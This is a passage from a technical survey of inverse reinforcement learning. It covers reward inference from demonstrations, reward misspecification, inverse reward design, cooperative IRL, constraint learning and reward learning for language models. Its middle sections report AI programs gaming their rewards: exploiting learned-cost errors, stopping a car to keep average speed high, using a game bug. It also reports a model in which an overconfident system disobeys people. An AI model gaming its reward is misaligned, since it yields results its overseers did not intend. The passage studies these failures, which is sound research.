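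No method can guarantee recovering the rest of the reward from such a learner. Someone who has settled on thrillers watches thrillers whether they find comedies nearly as good or unbearable, so an observer can't tell from the choices how much better thrillers are. Noise makes the problem easier. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the person keeps choosing with exponential noise while their estimates of the rewards converge to the truth, an observer can recover the rewards from the long-run frequencies of the choices, up to a constant that the observer must fix. Setting the scale again requires knowing how noisy the person is. It is still unknown whether there are comparable guarantees for predicting the noisy learner's choice probabilities.

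*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) replaces the model of behaviour with a declared limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible performance. A reward is acceptable if no demonstrator exceeds their limit under it. For example, the person with the cup spends 1.2 seconds near the laptop on average, and the three routes take 1, 2 and 4 seconds there. If w, the penalty per second near the laptop, is positive, the person loses 0.2w compared with the best route. If w is negative, so that being near the laptop is good, the person loses 2.8 times the size of w. A declared limit of 0.28 leaves all weights from −0.1 to 1.4. Each further demonstrator gives another range, and only the weights that fall in every range remain acceptable.

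A reward that gives all behaviour the same value always passes this test, so Kim and colleagues choose the acceptable reward that most favours the demonstrators over a policy known to be bad, such as acting at random. Here that gives w = 1.4. They prove that the set of acceptable rewards can approach the set an optimal demonstrator would have revealed, even if no demonstrator is close to optimal, as long as the demonstrators together cover enough of the task and the declared limits are tight.

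The test used a grid of 400 squares with 20 portals. Each simulated demonstrator knew how to use only one portal and ignored the others. The table shows how much the truly optimal policy loses under the learned reward, so lower is better.

| Number of demonstrators | Acceptable-reward method | Maximum-entropy model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| 20 | 0.043 | 0.550 |

The maximum-entropy model hardly improved because it assigns high reward to what demonstrators do often, and nearly all of them walked past any given portal. The new method combined what each demonstrator knew. Its weakness is that someone has to supply the declared limit. If the limit is too tight, it excludes the true reward, and if it is too loose, it excludes almost nothing. For Alice, the limit would have to be at least as large as the loss the donut causes her, which is hard to know before knowing what she values.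 Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking the results, and they leave a more principled way of choosing them to future work.

### Does one cost explain how people reach?

Arm movements are a good case for assuming near-optimality, because people have practised them all their lives and the goal is clear. In *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2026) asked whether a single cost can explain how different people reach. They used recordings that Berret and colleagues published in 2011, in which 15 people pointed at a vertical bar 20 times from each of five starting postures. The candidate cost had seven terms from movement research, including energy, joint acceleration and changes in torque.

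The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in the predicted joint angles, averaged over the five postures.

| Cost | Error |
|---|---|
| Changing weights, separate for each person and posture | 9.7° |
| Changing weights, separate for each person | 12.5° |
| Changing weights, the same for everyone | 12.5° |
| Fixed weights from the 2011 study | 15.7° |

A shared cost predicted the movements about as well as a separate cost for each person, which suggests that people trade off these quantities in similar ways. Its error was about 20 per cent lower than that of the fixed weights. The paper reports 27 per cent, but its overall figure for the shared cost doesn't match its results for the five postures and repeats the figures for a single posture from another test.

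The shared cost is also a looser explanation than "one cost" suggests, because its weights change during the movement, as in the box-lifting study. Here there can be up to half as many stages of weights as recorded time steps, which makes a close fit easier. Mehrdad and colleagues tested the cost on the same people and postures they had used to fit it. The error of 12.5 degrees is still large for a simple pointing movement.

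The two analyses also reach different conclusions about what people minimise. Berret and colleagues used fixed weights and found that energy was a major cost. With changing weights, joint acceleration dominated, especially at the start and end of the reach, and energy mattered little. Mehrdad and colleagues point out that many other combinations of costs fit the recordings as badly as the fixed weights did.

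## Which reward errors demonstrations prevent

An inferred cost can be better than a handwritten one even if it describes a person imperfectly. How much better it is depends on what is wrong with the handwritten cost. The designer may have chosen the wrong weights, left out a feature that matters, failed to anticipate a situation the machine will meet, or given the machine a goal it shouldn't have.

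These errors aren't equally harmful. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained programs on nine deliberately faulty rewards in simulations of road traffic, an epidemic, insulin treatment and a video game, and checked whether larger neural networks scored worse on the true reward. Four of the faulty rewards had the right features with the wrong weights, and larger networks scored worse with only one of these. The other five measured the wrong things or measured only part of the road network, and larger networks scored worse with four of them. These results suggest that wrong weights, the error demonstrations correct best, may be the least harmful, though nine hand-picked cases can't establish a rule, and one of the apparently harmless rewards did damage when training ran longer.

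### Four mistakes with a cup of coffee

In the earlier cup example, the straight route costs 10 + 3w and the detour costs 14, where w is the extra cost of each step above the laptop. The designer's w = 1 is too low, and a person who takes the detour shows that it should be at least 4/3. To find an upper limit, the robot also needs to see a case where the person chooses the straight route. Suppose the detour takes 24 steps on a larger table, and the person goes straight across. Then 10 + 3w is at most 24, so w is at most 14/3. The two demonstrations replace the designer's guess with a range, without anyone having to specify w. Demonstrations correct wrong weights directly in this way, provided the person's choices reflect the trade-off they want and not a bias.

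Now suppose a child sits at the table, and the designer included no feature for the distance between the cup and the child. The 14-step detour passes right by the child, so the person takes 20 steps to avoid both the child and the laptop. No value of w explains this, because the 14-step detour also avoids the laptop and is six steps shorter. A maximum-entropy fit treats the extra steps as noise, so the robot carries hot coffee past the child.

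A learned cost can correct the omission under three conditions. The robot's sensors must register where the child is, the cost function must be able to use that information, and the demonstrations must separate the child's effect from that of everything else. If the child always sits beside the laptop, a large penalty for being near the laptop predicts the demonstrations as well as a penalty for being near the child, and the mistake appears only when the child changes seats. A short list of features can also make a system overconfident about what people want. In the Future of Life Institute's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2018), Hadfield-Menell describes a model that he and his colleagues studied, in which a system that assumes people care about only a few things becomes overconfident in this way and disobeys them more often than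 it should.

Later, someone puts an open fish tank on the table. None of the recordings contains a fish tank, so they provide evidence about its weight in the cost only if it shares features with things the person did avoid. Otherwise, somebody has to think of recording new demonstrations with a tank in the scene. Demonstrations can also lack evidence when the robot can do things that its demonstrators can't. A person carrying a cup can't easily swing it over a seated guest's head, so the recordings don't show whether they would object to the robot doing so. A designer who doesn't know how far the arm reaches won't forbid the movement either. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) lists people's wrong beliefs about an agent among the reasons they misspecify rewards.

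Finally, suppose the person protects their own laptop but carries coffee straight over a flatmate's because it saves four steps. An accurate inference gives the flatmate's laptop a low weight, and more demonstrations by the same person only make that estimate more precise. Nothing in the recordings shows that the goal is bad, which is also why the highway learner copied the driver who hit cars. Correcting the goal requires another judgement, such as demonstrations by the flatmate or a rule about other people's property.

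### Optimising a learned cost too hard

When the robot cracked a plate, the researchers could see that the cost they had written for the dish rack was too aggressive. Errors in a learned cost are harder to find. The cost is most accurate near the demonstrations, and its values elsewhere depend on how the model extrapolates. An optimiser searches everywhere for the lowest cost, so it tends to find the places where the model has underestimated the cost.

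*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes this with a learned reward r that mixes the true quality q of an outcome with a spurious part s:

r = αq + (1 − α)s,

where α is the share of the true part. Let α be 1/2. A careful carry has q = 1 and s = 0, so its learned reward is 0.5. A fast swing that nobody demonstrated has q = 0, but by an accident of the fit it has s = 1.2, so its learned reward is 0.6. Suppose that a robot imitating people would choose the swing 1 per cent of the time. Optimisation multiplies each option's probability by exp(r/λ) and rescales, where a smaller λ means harder optimisation. With λ = 0.1 the robot swings the cup in 3 per cent of carries, with λ = 0.02 in 60 per cent, and with λ = 0.01 in more than 99 per cent. The learned reward is the same in all three cases. A weak optimiser hides its error and a strong one exposes it.

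Pan and colleagues tested programs in a traffic simulation with a hand-written reward, the average speed of the cars, which stood in for short journeys. Programs with small networks let a car merge from a slip road, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Programs with larger networks stopped the car on the slip road, which kept the average speed high but left its passengers stuck. Pan and colleagues also cite 2018 experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, which used learned rewards in three Atari games. When a program kept optimising a learned reward that was no longer being updated, its predicted score eventually became high while its real score was low.

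Some exploits depend more on the environment than on the reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed rewards from environments with bugs or missing restrictions, but notes that the two overlap. Some of Pan and colleagues' programs, rewarded for keeping a plane in the air without shooting, found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level. Demonstrations don't remove such a bug, and since no demonstrator uses it, the learned cost of using it is another extrapolation.

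One protection, used in guided cost learning, is to keep updating the cost as the robot's behaviour changes. Once the robot starts swinging the cup, the next update raises the cost of swinging because the demonstrators never do it. This protection lasts only as long as the updates continue. In the almond-pouring experiment, a new controller that had to learn from the frozen cost did much worse. The updates also penalise real improvements, since they raise the cost of whatever the demonstrators don't do.

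Another protection is to stay close to the demonstrations. In the example, λ sets the penalty for departing from what people do, and a high penalty kept the swing rare. But a robot that stays close to its demonstrators can't do much better than they did, and the demonstrations give it little guidance when the table looks different. A planner can instead keep several cost functions that fit the evidence and choose behaviour that is acceptable even under the least favourable one, but it then needs a way to decide which cost functions are plausible.

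### Treating a written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) tries to infer what a designer probably meant from the reward they wrote. In its example, an engineer expects a robot to meet grass and dirt on the way to a target, and writes a reward for getting there quickly and staying off the grass. The robot later meets lava, which the engineer never thought about, and may drive straight through it if it takes the reward literally.

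Designers usually test a reward in some environment and keep it if the behaviour looks good. The written reward is therefore evidence about what the designer wants in that environment, and says little about others. Let w̃ be the written weights, w the intended ones, and φ̃ the average feature totals the robot produces when it optimises w̃ in the training environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward if the resulting behaviour is good by the intended reward:

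P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w · φ̃),

where β measures how good the designer is at this. Bayes' rule reverses the direction of the inference:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w).

Here P(w) is the prior probability of the intended weights, and Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written.

The training environment contains no lava, so the lava total in φ̃ is zero whichever reward the engineer writes. The lava weight then drops out of both the exponential and Z(w), so its posterior is the same as its prior. The robot therefore learns nothing from the lack of a lava penalty in the engineer's reward, but it does learn from the weight on grass, because the engineer could see what that weight did.

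To use the result, the robot draws a sample of weights w₁, w₂ and so on from this distribution and picks the trajectory whose worst reward is highest:

choose τ to maximise the smallest of wᵢ · φ(τ).

Suppose each step has a reward of −1, and the sampled weights for a step on lava are −5, 0 and 5. A shortcut takes four steps, one of them on lava, and a detour takes seven. The shortcut's reward is −9, −4 or 1, and the detour's is always −7. A planner that maximises the expected reward takes the shortcut, because its average is −4, while the worst-case planner takes the detour, because the shortcut's reward could be −9.

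Adding a constant to a feature can change which trajectory has the best worst case, though not which has the best average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points for each feature's zero, and comparing each trajectory with the average features from training worked best. They also found it safer to take the worst case separately at each step. One sampled set of weights with a large penalty for lava is then enough to keep the robot off it, even if all its other weights are wrong.

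Computing Z(w) exactly would require solving a planning problem for every reward the engineer might have written. One approximation uses a random sample of these rewards. Another turns the problem back into ordinary cost inference. The robot computes how it would behave in training under the written reward, then applies the maximum-entropy model as if it had seen β demonstrations of that behaviour.

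In simulation, the training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, while 5 per cent of each test map was lava. When each terrain had its own feature, the cautious robot reliably avoided the lava, but the literal robot did not. A second test simulated an exploitable reward by giving the robot two sensors whose readings matched throughout training. On the test maps, one sensor classified lava as the target and the other classified it as grass. The literal robot drove to the lava, while the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors identified.

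In a harder version, the robot had no lava feature, only 50 numbers describing each square. When the written reward was a weighted sum of these numbers, the results were nearly as good as before. All methods did much worse when a classifier first labelled each square as grass, dirt or target, because it sometimes labelled lava as target.

An arm that plans like this would steer around the fish tank, but also around a harmless new tablecloth. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot avoids a giant pot of gold as readily as lava, and they suggest using its uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer. The method needs a prior that includes something close to the intended reward. They don't expect this if, for example, the only features are terrain colours. The method would also infer a bad goal if that is what the engineer intended. The experiments didn't use rewards written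 by people, and the model of designers' mistakes doesn't include systematic bias.

### When the person is teaching

A person who knows that a robot is learning may choose to teach it rather than perform the task as well as possible. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) describe someone making coffee while a robot watches. Showing the robot where the spare coffee is and what to do if the pot has stood on the hotplate too long would teach it more than making the coffee efficiently. They also point out that the robot shouldn't adopt the person's reward as its own, since learning that someone wants coffee in the morning shouldn't make the robot want coffee itself.

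They therefore model the situation as a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ that only the person knows. Both players observe the state and each other's actions, and the robot begins with a prior over θ. Neither is explicitly told to teach or to learn, but both can gain from doing so.

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" gives an example in which a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers all values of θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The person first makes two items in any combination, and the robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. If θ = 0.49, staples are worth slightly more, so a person who maximizes the value of their own items makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that θ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25,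 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, their items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot infers that they value the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

Making one of each is better whenever 1 + 50 exceeds 92(1 − θ) and 92θ, that is, for θ between 41/92 and 51/92. The expert performance that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes is therefore not always the person's best choice, even when the robot expects it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that experienced users will probably depart from that assumption. They prove two further results:

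- The best joint plan is the solution of a planning problem for a single agent. The robot needs to remember only the current state and its beliefs about θ.
- If the robot later works alone and can learn nothing more, it should act as if θ equalled its average belief.

The robot should plan for the average reward if its beliefs about the reward are well founded. For lava, the prior is little more than a guess, so the worst-case planner guards against that guess being wrong.

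Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared expert and teaching demonstrations in a grid world, using 500 randomly drawn rewards and a simulated person. The expert went straight to the best square and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. The teacher also visited other good areas, and the robot performed better afterwards. Teaching worked best when the robot assumed moderate noise in the person's behaviour. A robot learns nothing if it assumes the behaviour is random, and it can't distinguish between rewards that lead to the same best path if it assumes the behaviour is perfect.

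The optimal plans assume that person and robot have agreed on how to interpret each other's actions, but in practice the robot has to guess whether the person is teaching. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that watches someone cross a park on the pavement and tries to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is allowed, an ordinary walker uses either surface equally often, whereas a teacher always walks on the grass. Suppose the robot initially thinks both answers equally likely. Seeing someone on the pavement lowers the probability that grass is allowed to 1/3 if the robot assumes an ordinary walker, and to zero if it assumes a teacher. If the person was just walking, a robot that assumed a teacher is now certain that grass is forbidden, and it may be wrong.

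Milli and Dragan prove that one of these mistakes is never worse than the other. Write U(person, robot) for the pair's payoff. Then

U(teaches, expects performance) ≥ U(performs, expects performance) ≥ U(performs, expects teaching).

The first inequality holds because a teacher, by definition, does at least as well with this robot as someone who just performs the task. The second holds because a robot that expects an ordinary performance makes the best possible use of one. Mistaking a lesson for an ordinary performance is therefore safer than the reverse.

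Milli and Dragan tested this with recordings of 60 people moving through a grid in which each of three tile colours was either safe or deducted two points. Some participants earned points only for themselves, while others also earned the points of a learner who would watch them. As predicted, the robot designed to interpret demonstrations as teaching did worst with people who weren't teaching, and it did no better than the literal robot with people who were. Making the model of the teachers more accurate didn't help, because a model can predict actions better and still lead to worse inferences about the reward. Milli and Dragan warn against replacing the problem of specifying an objective with the possibly harder problem of specifying how a human behaves.

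One suggestion is to make robots easier to teach. Simulations of a shared cooking task in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) also suggest that teaching helps. Averaged over four assumptions the robot might make about the person's behaviour, the pair made the right recipe 94 per cent of the time when the simulated person taught and 70 per cent when the person merely performed well. The person's behaviour mattered much more than the robot's assumption about it. Real people may find teaching difficult, however. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* notes that optimal teaching requires a person to think about how the robot learns as well as about the task.

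### Learning what is forbidden

The person who went straight over the laptop on the larger table treated doing so as a cost to weigh against extra steps. But people won't make every such trade-off. A parent may refuse to carry boiling water over a child however long the detour is, and no finite weight can express that refusal in every possible layout.

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, infer prohibitions from the cheaper options that a demonstrator didn't take. Suppose the cost is known to be the number of steps, and a person who always takes the cheapest permitted route uses one with 14 steps. Every shorter route that the arm could physically follow must then break some unknown rule. The method has three steps:

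1. Starting from a demonstration, it samples trajectories that cost less and respect all the known limits, such as the dynamics and the start and end points.
2. It divides the space into cells. Every cell on a demonstrated route is safe, and every cheaper trajectory contains at least one forbidden cell.
3. An integer program, which here sets each cell to 0 or 1, looks for maps of forbidden cells that satisfy all these conditions. A cell is certainly forbidden if no consistent map leaves it safe.

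If a lower-cost route passes through ten unexplored cells, any of the ten could be the forbidden one. Chou and colleagues therefore also sample routes that differ from the demonstration in only a small part. If such a route crosses only one unexplored cell, that cell must be forbidden.

One example is a grid of 25 cells with a U-shaped forbidden area, which has 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible maps before any demonstrations. Four demonstrations leave 256 maps if one uses only the cells that the demonstrator visited, and 3 if one also uses the lower-cost routes that the demonstrator avoided. No further demonstration could distinguish between those three. In general, the method can prove only that the outer layer of a forbidden region is forbidden, and that layer is no thicker than the distance the system can move in one step. A trajectory that goes deeper has to cross the outer layer first,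 which is enough to explain why the demonstrator avoided that trajectory.

The method relies heavily on the known cost. If the person took the long route to say hello to someone, the method would infer that the shorter routes were forbidden. Chou and colleagues allow for demonstrators who are a limited amount worse than optimal. For people steering a simulated car, they treated routes as certainly unsafe if their cost was at least 10 per cent lower than the demonstration's, and treated smaller differences as weaker evidence. Failed attempts can also help. In *Credit Assignment Safety Learning from Human Demonstrations*, Prabhakar and Billard (2021) ran a preliminary simulation with one obstacle and labelled whole demonstrations as failures or successes of varying quality. Their method located the obstacle by assuming that any point successful runs also visited did not cause a failure.

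Most later methods still assume that the reward is known. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the many combinations of rewards and constraints that can explain the same behaviour. Even with a known reward, several constraints usually fit, and a common remedy is to choose the smallest set that explains the demonstrations.

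The survey also shows why the difference between a penalty and a ban matters in new conditions. In the cup example, a penalty of w = 2 and a ban on the space above the laptop both explain the 14-step detour. If a new obstacle lengthens the detour to 20 steps, the robot with the penalty goes over the laptop, because 10 + 3 × 2 = 16 is less than 20. The robot with the ban still takes the detour, and if the detour is blocked, it has no permitted route.

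Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that the constraint these methods learn depends on the dynamics, although Liu and colleagues describe the one in their own example as independent of them. A household robot rolling towards a glass table at 1 metre per second needs half a metre to stop if its brakes slow it by 1 metre per second every second. If it can't swerve, a collision is already inevitable from 40 centimetres away at that speed. A competent demonstrator avoids that state just as carefully as the collision itself, so the two can't be told apart from demonstrations. The inferred constraint therefore covers every state from which failure is inevitable. A second robot with brakes half as strong needs a full metre to stop. Under the first robot's constraint, 80 centimetres would count as a safe distance at that speed,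 and the second robot would hit the table.

Most tests of these methods use simulations, and Liu and colleagues call real-world control a crucial next step. They also note that most methods learn fixed constraints, whereas the safe distance between two cars changes with speed, traffic and weather. A fixed minimum distance could be too cautious in some conditions and dangerous in others.

### Rewards that people can read

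If a learned cost were readable, people could check it for mistakes before a robot optimised it. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write the inferred reward as a short Python program. The model proposes several programs based on expert and random trajectories. An evolutionary search then keeps the programs that best separate expert states from the others, as measured by the adversarial IRL score, and the model revises them using the states they get wrong. If necessary, an agent trains on the best program, and its trajectories become new counterexamples. Guided cost learning protects against exploitation in the same way.

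Sapora and colleagues tested GRACE on BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds with tasks such as opening a particular door. The table shows the success rate after training on each reward. GRACE used 8 expert trajectories per task, and Ho and Ermon's imitation method used 2,000.

| Task | True reward | Ho and Ermon's method | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open two doors | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Pick up an object at a given location | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
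| Open the matching door (a new task) | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Many tasks with one reward | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.92 |

GRACE did much worse than the true reward on the matching-door task, which Sapora and colleagues created so that the language model couldn't have seen it before. On simulated robots it did about as well as earlier methods, except on the humanoid, where Ho and Ermon's method with 200 demonstrations scored higher. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model has trouble reasoning about the long lists of numbers that describe the humanoid. They consider neural networks better suited to high-dimensional inputs such as camera images, so the most readable rewards are available for tasks with the simplest inputs.

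A perfect score in the search means only that the program ranks the expert's states above the others in the data. If the laptop always stood on the left of the table, a program that rewarded keeping the cup on the right would also get a perfect score. A reader would notice that the code never mentions a laptop. The same omission is very hard to see in a network with thousands of weights. Sapora and colleagues measured how often programs reused each other's functions, but not whether readers could find mistakes like this one.

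Reading the code is unlikely to help equally with every error. A weight of 1.5 on the laptop is easy to find, but the reader may be no better at judging it than the designer who couldn't choose the number. A reader will notice that the fish tank is missing only if they think of fish tanks. A line that gives the flatmate's laptop a cost of zero is easy to spot, and the flatmate would be a good person to read it.

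## Learning rewards from demonstrations for language models

Language models also learn from demonstrations, which are complete written answers. A language model produces an answer one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The state is the prompt plus the answer so far, and the action is the next token. The policy is the model itself, which gives every possible next token a probability. The dynamics append the chosen token to the text, so they are deterministic and fully known. If the prompt asks how to get coffee out of a keyboard and someone writes "Unplug it first", then in one step the state is the prompt followed by "Unplug it" and the action is "first".

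*Supervised fine-tuning* further trains a model that can already predict general text on such answers. It is behavioural cloning with the logarithmic loss, so training raises the probability of each token the demonstrator wrote, given the text before it.

A demonstration contains a good answer but no bad ones. From "Unplug it first" alone, a learner can't tell whether a longer answer would have been better or whether leaving out the warning would have been a serious mistake. Comparisons provide this kind of evidence. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between two answers to the same prompt, and a *reward model* learns to predict their choices. The usual assumption is that

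P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))),

which is the exponential-noise model with two options. If A's reward is one unit higher, people choose A 73 per cent of the time. People can often judge an answer that they couldn't have written. But comparisons only cover answers that somebody has produced, and when people disagree, the majority may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no single reward explains.

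A machine can check the result of a mathematics problem or a computer program, but no such check exists for advice about keyboards. An automatic check can score any number of new attempts, though it doesn't measure everything that matters, such as whether the explanation makes sense.

### The reward implied by fine-tuning

For language models, copying demonstrations and inferring a reward from them are less distinct than they were for the robot arm. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond Imitation* that supervised fine-tuning is a special case of IQ-Learn, which first learns Q and then calculates the reward from it.

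A language model computes a score for each candidate token, then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. Li and colleagues treat the score of token a after text s as Q(s, a). If V(s) is the logarithm of that sum, then

log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Each token leads to exactly one next text s′. Without discounting, the soft Bellman equation is therefore Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′), and the implied reward is

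r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′).

IQ-Learn trains Q to maximise the demonstrations' total reward minus V(s₀), the value of the prompt. When the rewards are added up over a whole answer, the intermediate V terms cancel, leaving the sum of log π(a|s) over the demonstrator's tokens, plus V(s₀), minus the value of the finished answer. The objective subtracts V(s₀), and the value of the finished answer is zero, so only the sum of log π(a|s) remains. Supervised fine-tuning maximises the same sum.

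The proof assumes that text grows only by appending tokens and that probabilities come from scores in the way described, which are both true of ordinary language models. For the proof to apply, the analyst must also choose to use no discounting and to leave out IQ-Learn's usual penalty on large rewards. Li and colleagues also prove that the reward error is at most proportional to the policy error, but that result requires a penalty that curves upwards everywhere, so it doesn't cover the case where fine-tuning and IQ-Learn coincide.

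Even an untrained model has an implied reward, because the reward has the same form as the earlier formula for rewards compatible with a known policy, and the demonstrations leave V undetermined. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a fine-tuned model has learned what its demonstrators wanted. The ambiguity in V matters less for text than it did for the two buttons, because V enters only as potential shaping and the dynamics never change.

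Li and colleagues therefore drop V and start from log π(a|s) as the reward for each token. This favours short answers, because a log-probability is never positive. Three tokens, each with probability 0.8, have a total reward of −0.67, while ten tokens, each with probability 0.9, have a total of −1.05. To correct this, they save a copy of the model halfway through fine-tuning and subtract the log-probability that the copy assigns to the same token. If the copy assigned probability 0.7 to each token of the short answer and 0.8 to each token of the long one, the totals would become 0.40 and 1.18, so the long answer would have the higher reward.

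They tested this reward on four models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each one on 100,000 demonstrations, then trained it further on the same prompts with the new reward. Across three sets of test prompts, GPT-4o preferred the final model's answers to the fine-tuned model's 55 to 67 per cent of the time. Without the halfway copy, the figure was 40 to 51 per cent, so the theorem's reward did not improve the models by itself. The gain came from rewarding whatever the second half of fine-tuning had made more probable.

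### Judging and producing

Preferences can also train a language model directly. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model. RLHF first fits a reward model to the comparisons, then trains the language model to score well on it. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) asks why anyone should use two steps when both methods use the same data. A reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from, and the answers the language model generates add none.

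DAgger's advantage is that it trains the learner to recover from its own mistakes. This doesn't obviously apply to a language model, which normally can't delete a token it has written. Swamy and colleagues also prove that the two routes lead to the same policy if reward models and policies can represent the same rewards and every optimisation is exact.

In practice, the two-step route usually works better. Swamy and colleagues compared the two routes on summarisation, using the open Pythia models. Both routes had the same fine-tuned starting model, comparisons, optimiser and settings. For the two-step route, the policy generated 25 summaries of each text, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, this route led by 10 to 12 percentage points at every amount of data they tried. Training with the reward model also improved a policy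 that had already been trained directly on the same comparisons.

Their explanation is that judging can be easier to learn than producing. Judging a route through a maze only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while producing one requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. If training finds a simple judge first, the second step only has to search the policies that are best under simple judges. This resembles Abbeel and Ng's argument that a reward can be more succinct than a policy. But here the reward model is as large as the policy, so the simplicity has to come from neural networks' tendency to learn simple functions first, instead of from a short list of features.

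Several results fit this explanation. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries almost as well as full-sized ones. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for the second step barely helped, which counts against the idea that extra practice is what matters. Swamy and colleagues then looked for tasks where judging should be as hard as producing, and where the advantage should therefore disappear:

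- With summaries of only two words, there is little planning to do. The two-step route gained about 1 percentage point.
- In another test, the score was the overlap with a reference summary written by a person. A judge would have to know the reference summary, and anyone who knows it can simply copy it. The two-step route gained nothing.

The overlap test is the stronger evidence, because two-word summaries leave any method little room to improve. Another round of direct training still raised the score slightly in the overlap test, so improvement was possible. Swamy and colleagues present their explanation as the one with the least evidence against it, and all their own experiments concern summaries.

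The explanation also suggests a limit on rewards extracted from a fine-tuned model. Swamy and colleagues point out that a reward made of a policy's token probabilities behaves more like a Q-function, which is as hard to learn as the policy. In their tests, reward models of this form predicted held-out preferences less accurately than models that scored whole answers.

### Rewards for reasoning

If judging is easier to learn, it may help to learn a judge from demonstrations before practising. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) does this with written-out solutions to problems, using a version of adversarial IRL.

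A discriminator that separates the expert's solutions from the model's could succeed just by recognising the expert's style. Fanconi and colleagues therefore sort solutions mainly by their final answers. Expert solutions count as good, and so do the model's own solutions if they reach the expert's answer. The model's other solutions count as bad, as do expert solutions that the researchers have altered to contain mistakes. The discriminator estimates the probability D that a token belongs to a good solution, and the token's reward is log D − log(1 − D). Training alternates between three discriminator updates and one language model update.

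The discriminator can score every token, every fifteenth token or only the last one. The table shows the average percentage of test questions that three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters answered correctly when the discriminator scored only the last token. The final column shows the models' accuracy when a program with access to the correct answers supplied the reward.

| Test | Supervised fine-tuning | Learned reward | Reward for correct answers |
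|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 71.1 | 85.6 | 88.0 |
| Mixed subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 49.7 | 49.1 | 53.0 |
| Medicine (MedReason) | 70.8 | 71.2 | 74.6 |

The learned reward did nearly as well as the answer checker in mathematics, but on the other two tests it was no better on average than copying the demonstrations. Scoring every token gave more detailed feedback but made training unstable. One model scored 70.1 per cent in mathematics after fine-tuning but only 38.4 per cent with a per-token reward.

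Much of the useful evidence comes from comparing the model's final answer with the expert's. Fanconi and colleagues found that a smaller model solved 56 per cent of the mathematics problems when trained with this comparison, but 31 per cent when the discriminator only had to tell the expert's solutions from the model's. If the expert's answer is right, a model that matches it is also right. The method can do without a separate answer key only because the demonstrations contain the answers, and it would be hard to apply to questions without a short final answer.

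After training, a model can also use the learned reward by attempting a problem 16 times and returning the attempt with the highest reward. This raised accuracy in 26 of 27 combinations of model, test and scoring method. The model that had fallen to 38.4 per cent gained the most, 17.4 percentage points, but remained well below plain fine-tuning.

Fanconi and colleagues also inserted one mistake into each of a set of correct mathematics solutions and looked for the sharpest drop in reward. The sharpest drop was within one token of the mistake 48 to 66 per cent of the time, depending on the model, against about 12 per cent by chance. The mistakes were changed numbers and swapped arithmetic signs, which the discriminator had also seen in training, so the test is weaker evidence of how well it would find a model's own errors.

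### A reward with eight features

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) restricts the reward so that people can inspect it, as GRACE did by writing the reward as a program. Its method, PARED, describes each answer by eight numbers: a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score from another language model, the proportions of five topics, and the answer's length. A discriminator learns to distinguish demonstrations from the model's answers using these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products, for 44 weights in all. The reward is log D, where D is now the probability that an answer is a demonstration. The discriminator can do no better than chance once the demonstrations and the model's answers have the same averages for all 44 quantities, which is Abbeel and Ng's condition on feature expectations.

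The demonstrations in the main experiment were 4,000 answers written by GPT-5.1, half for adults and half for children. The learner was a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared each trained version's answers with the original model's on 400 new prompts per audience. The table shows how often it preferred the trained version, excluding ties.

| Training | Preferred to the original model |
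|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 79.0% |
| PARED without fine-tuning | 72.1% |
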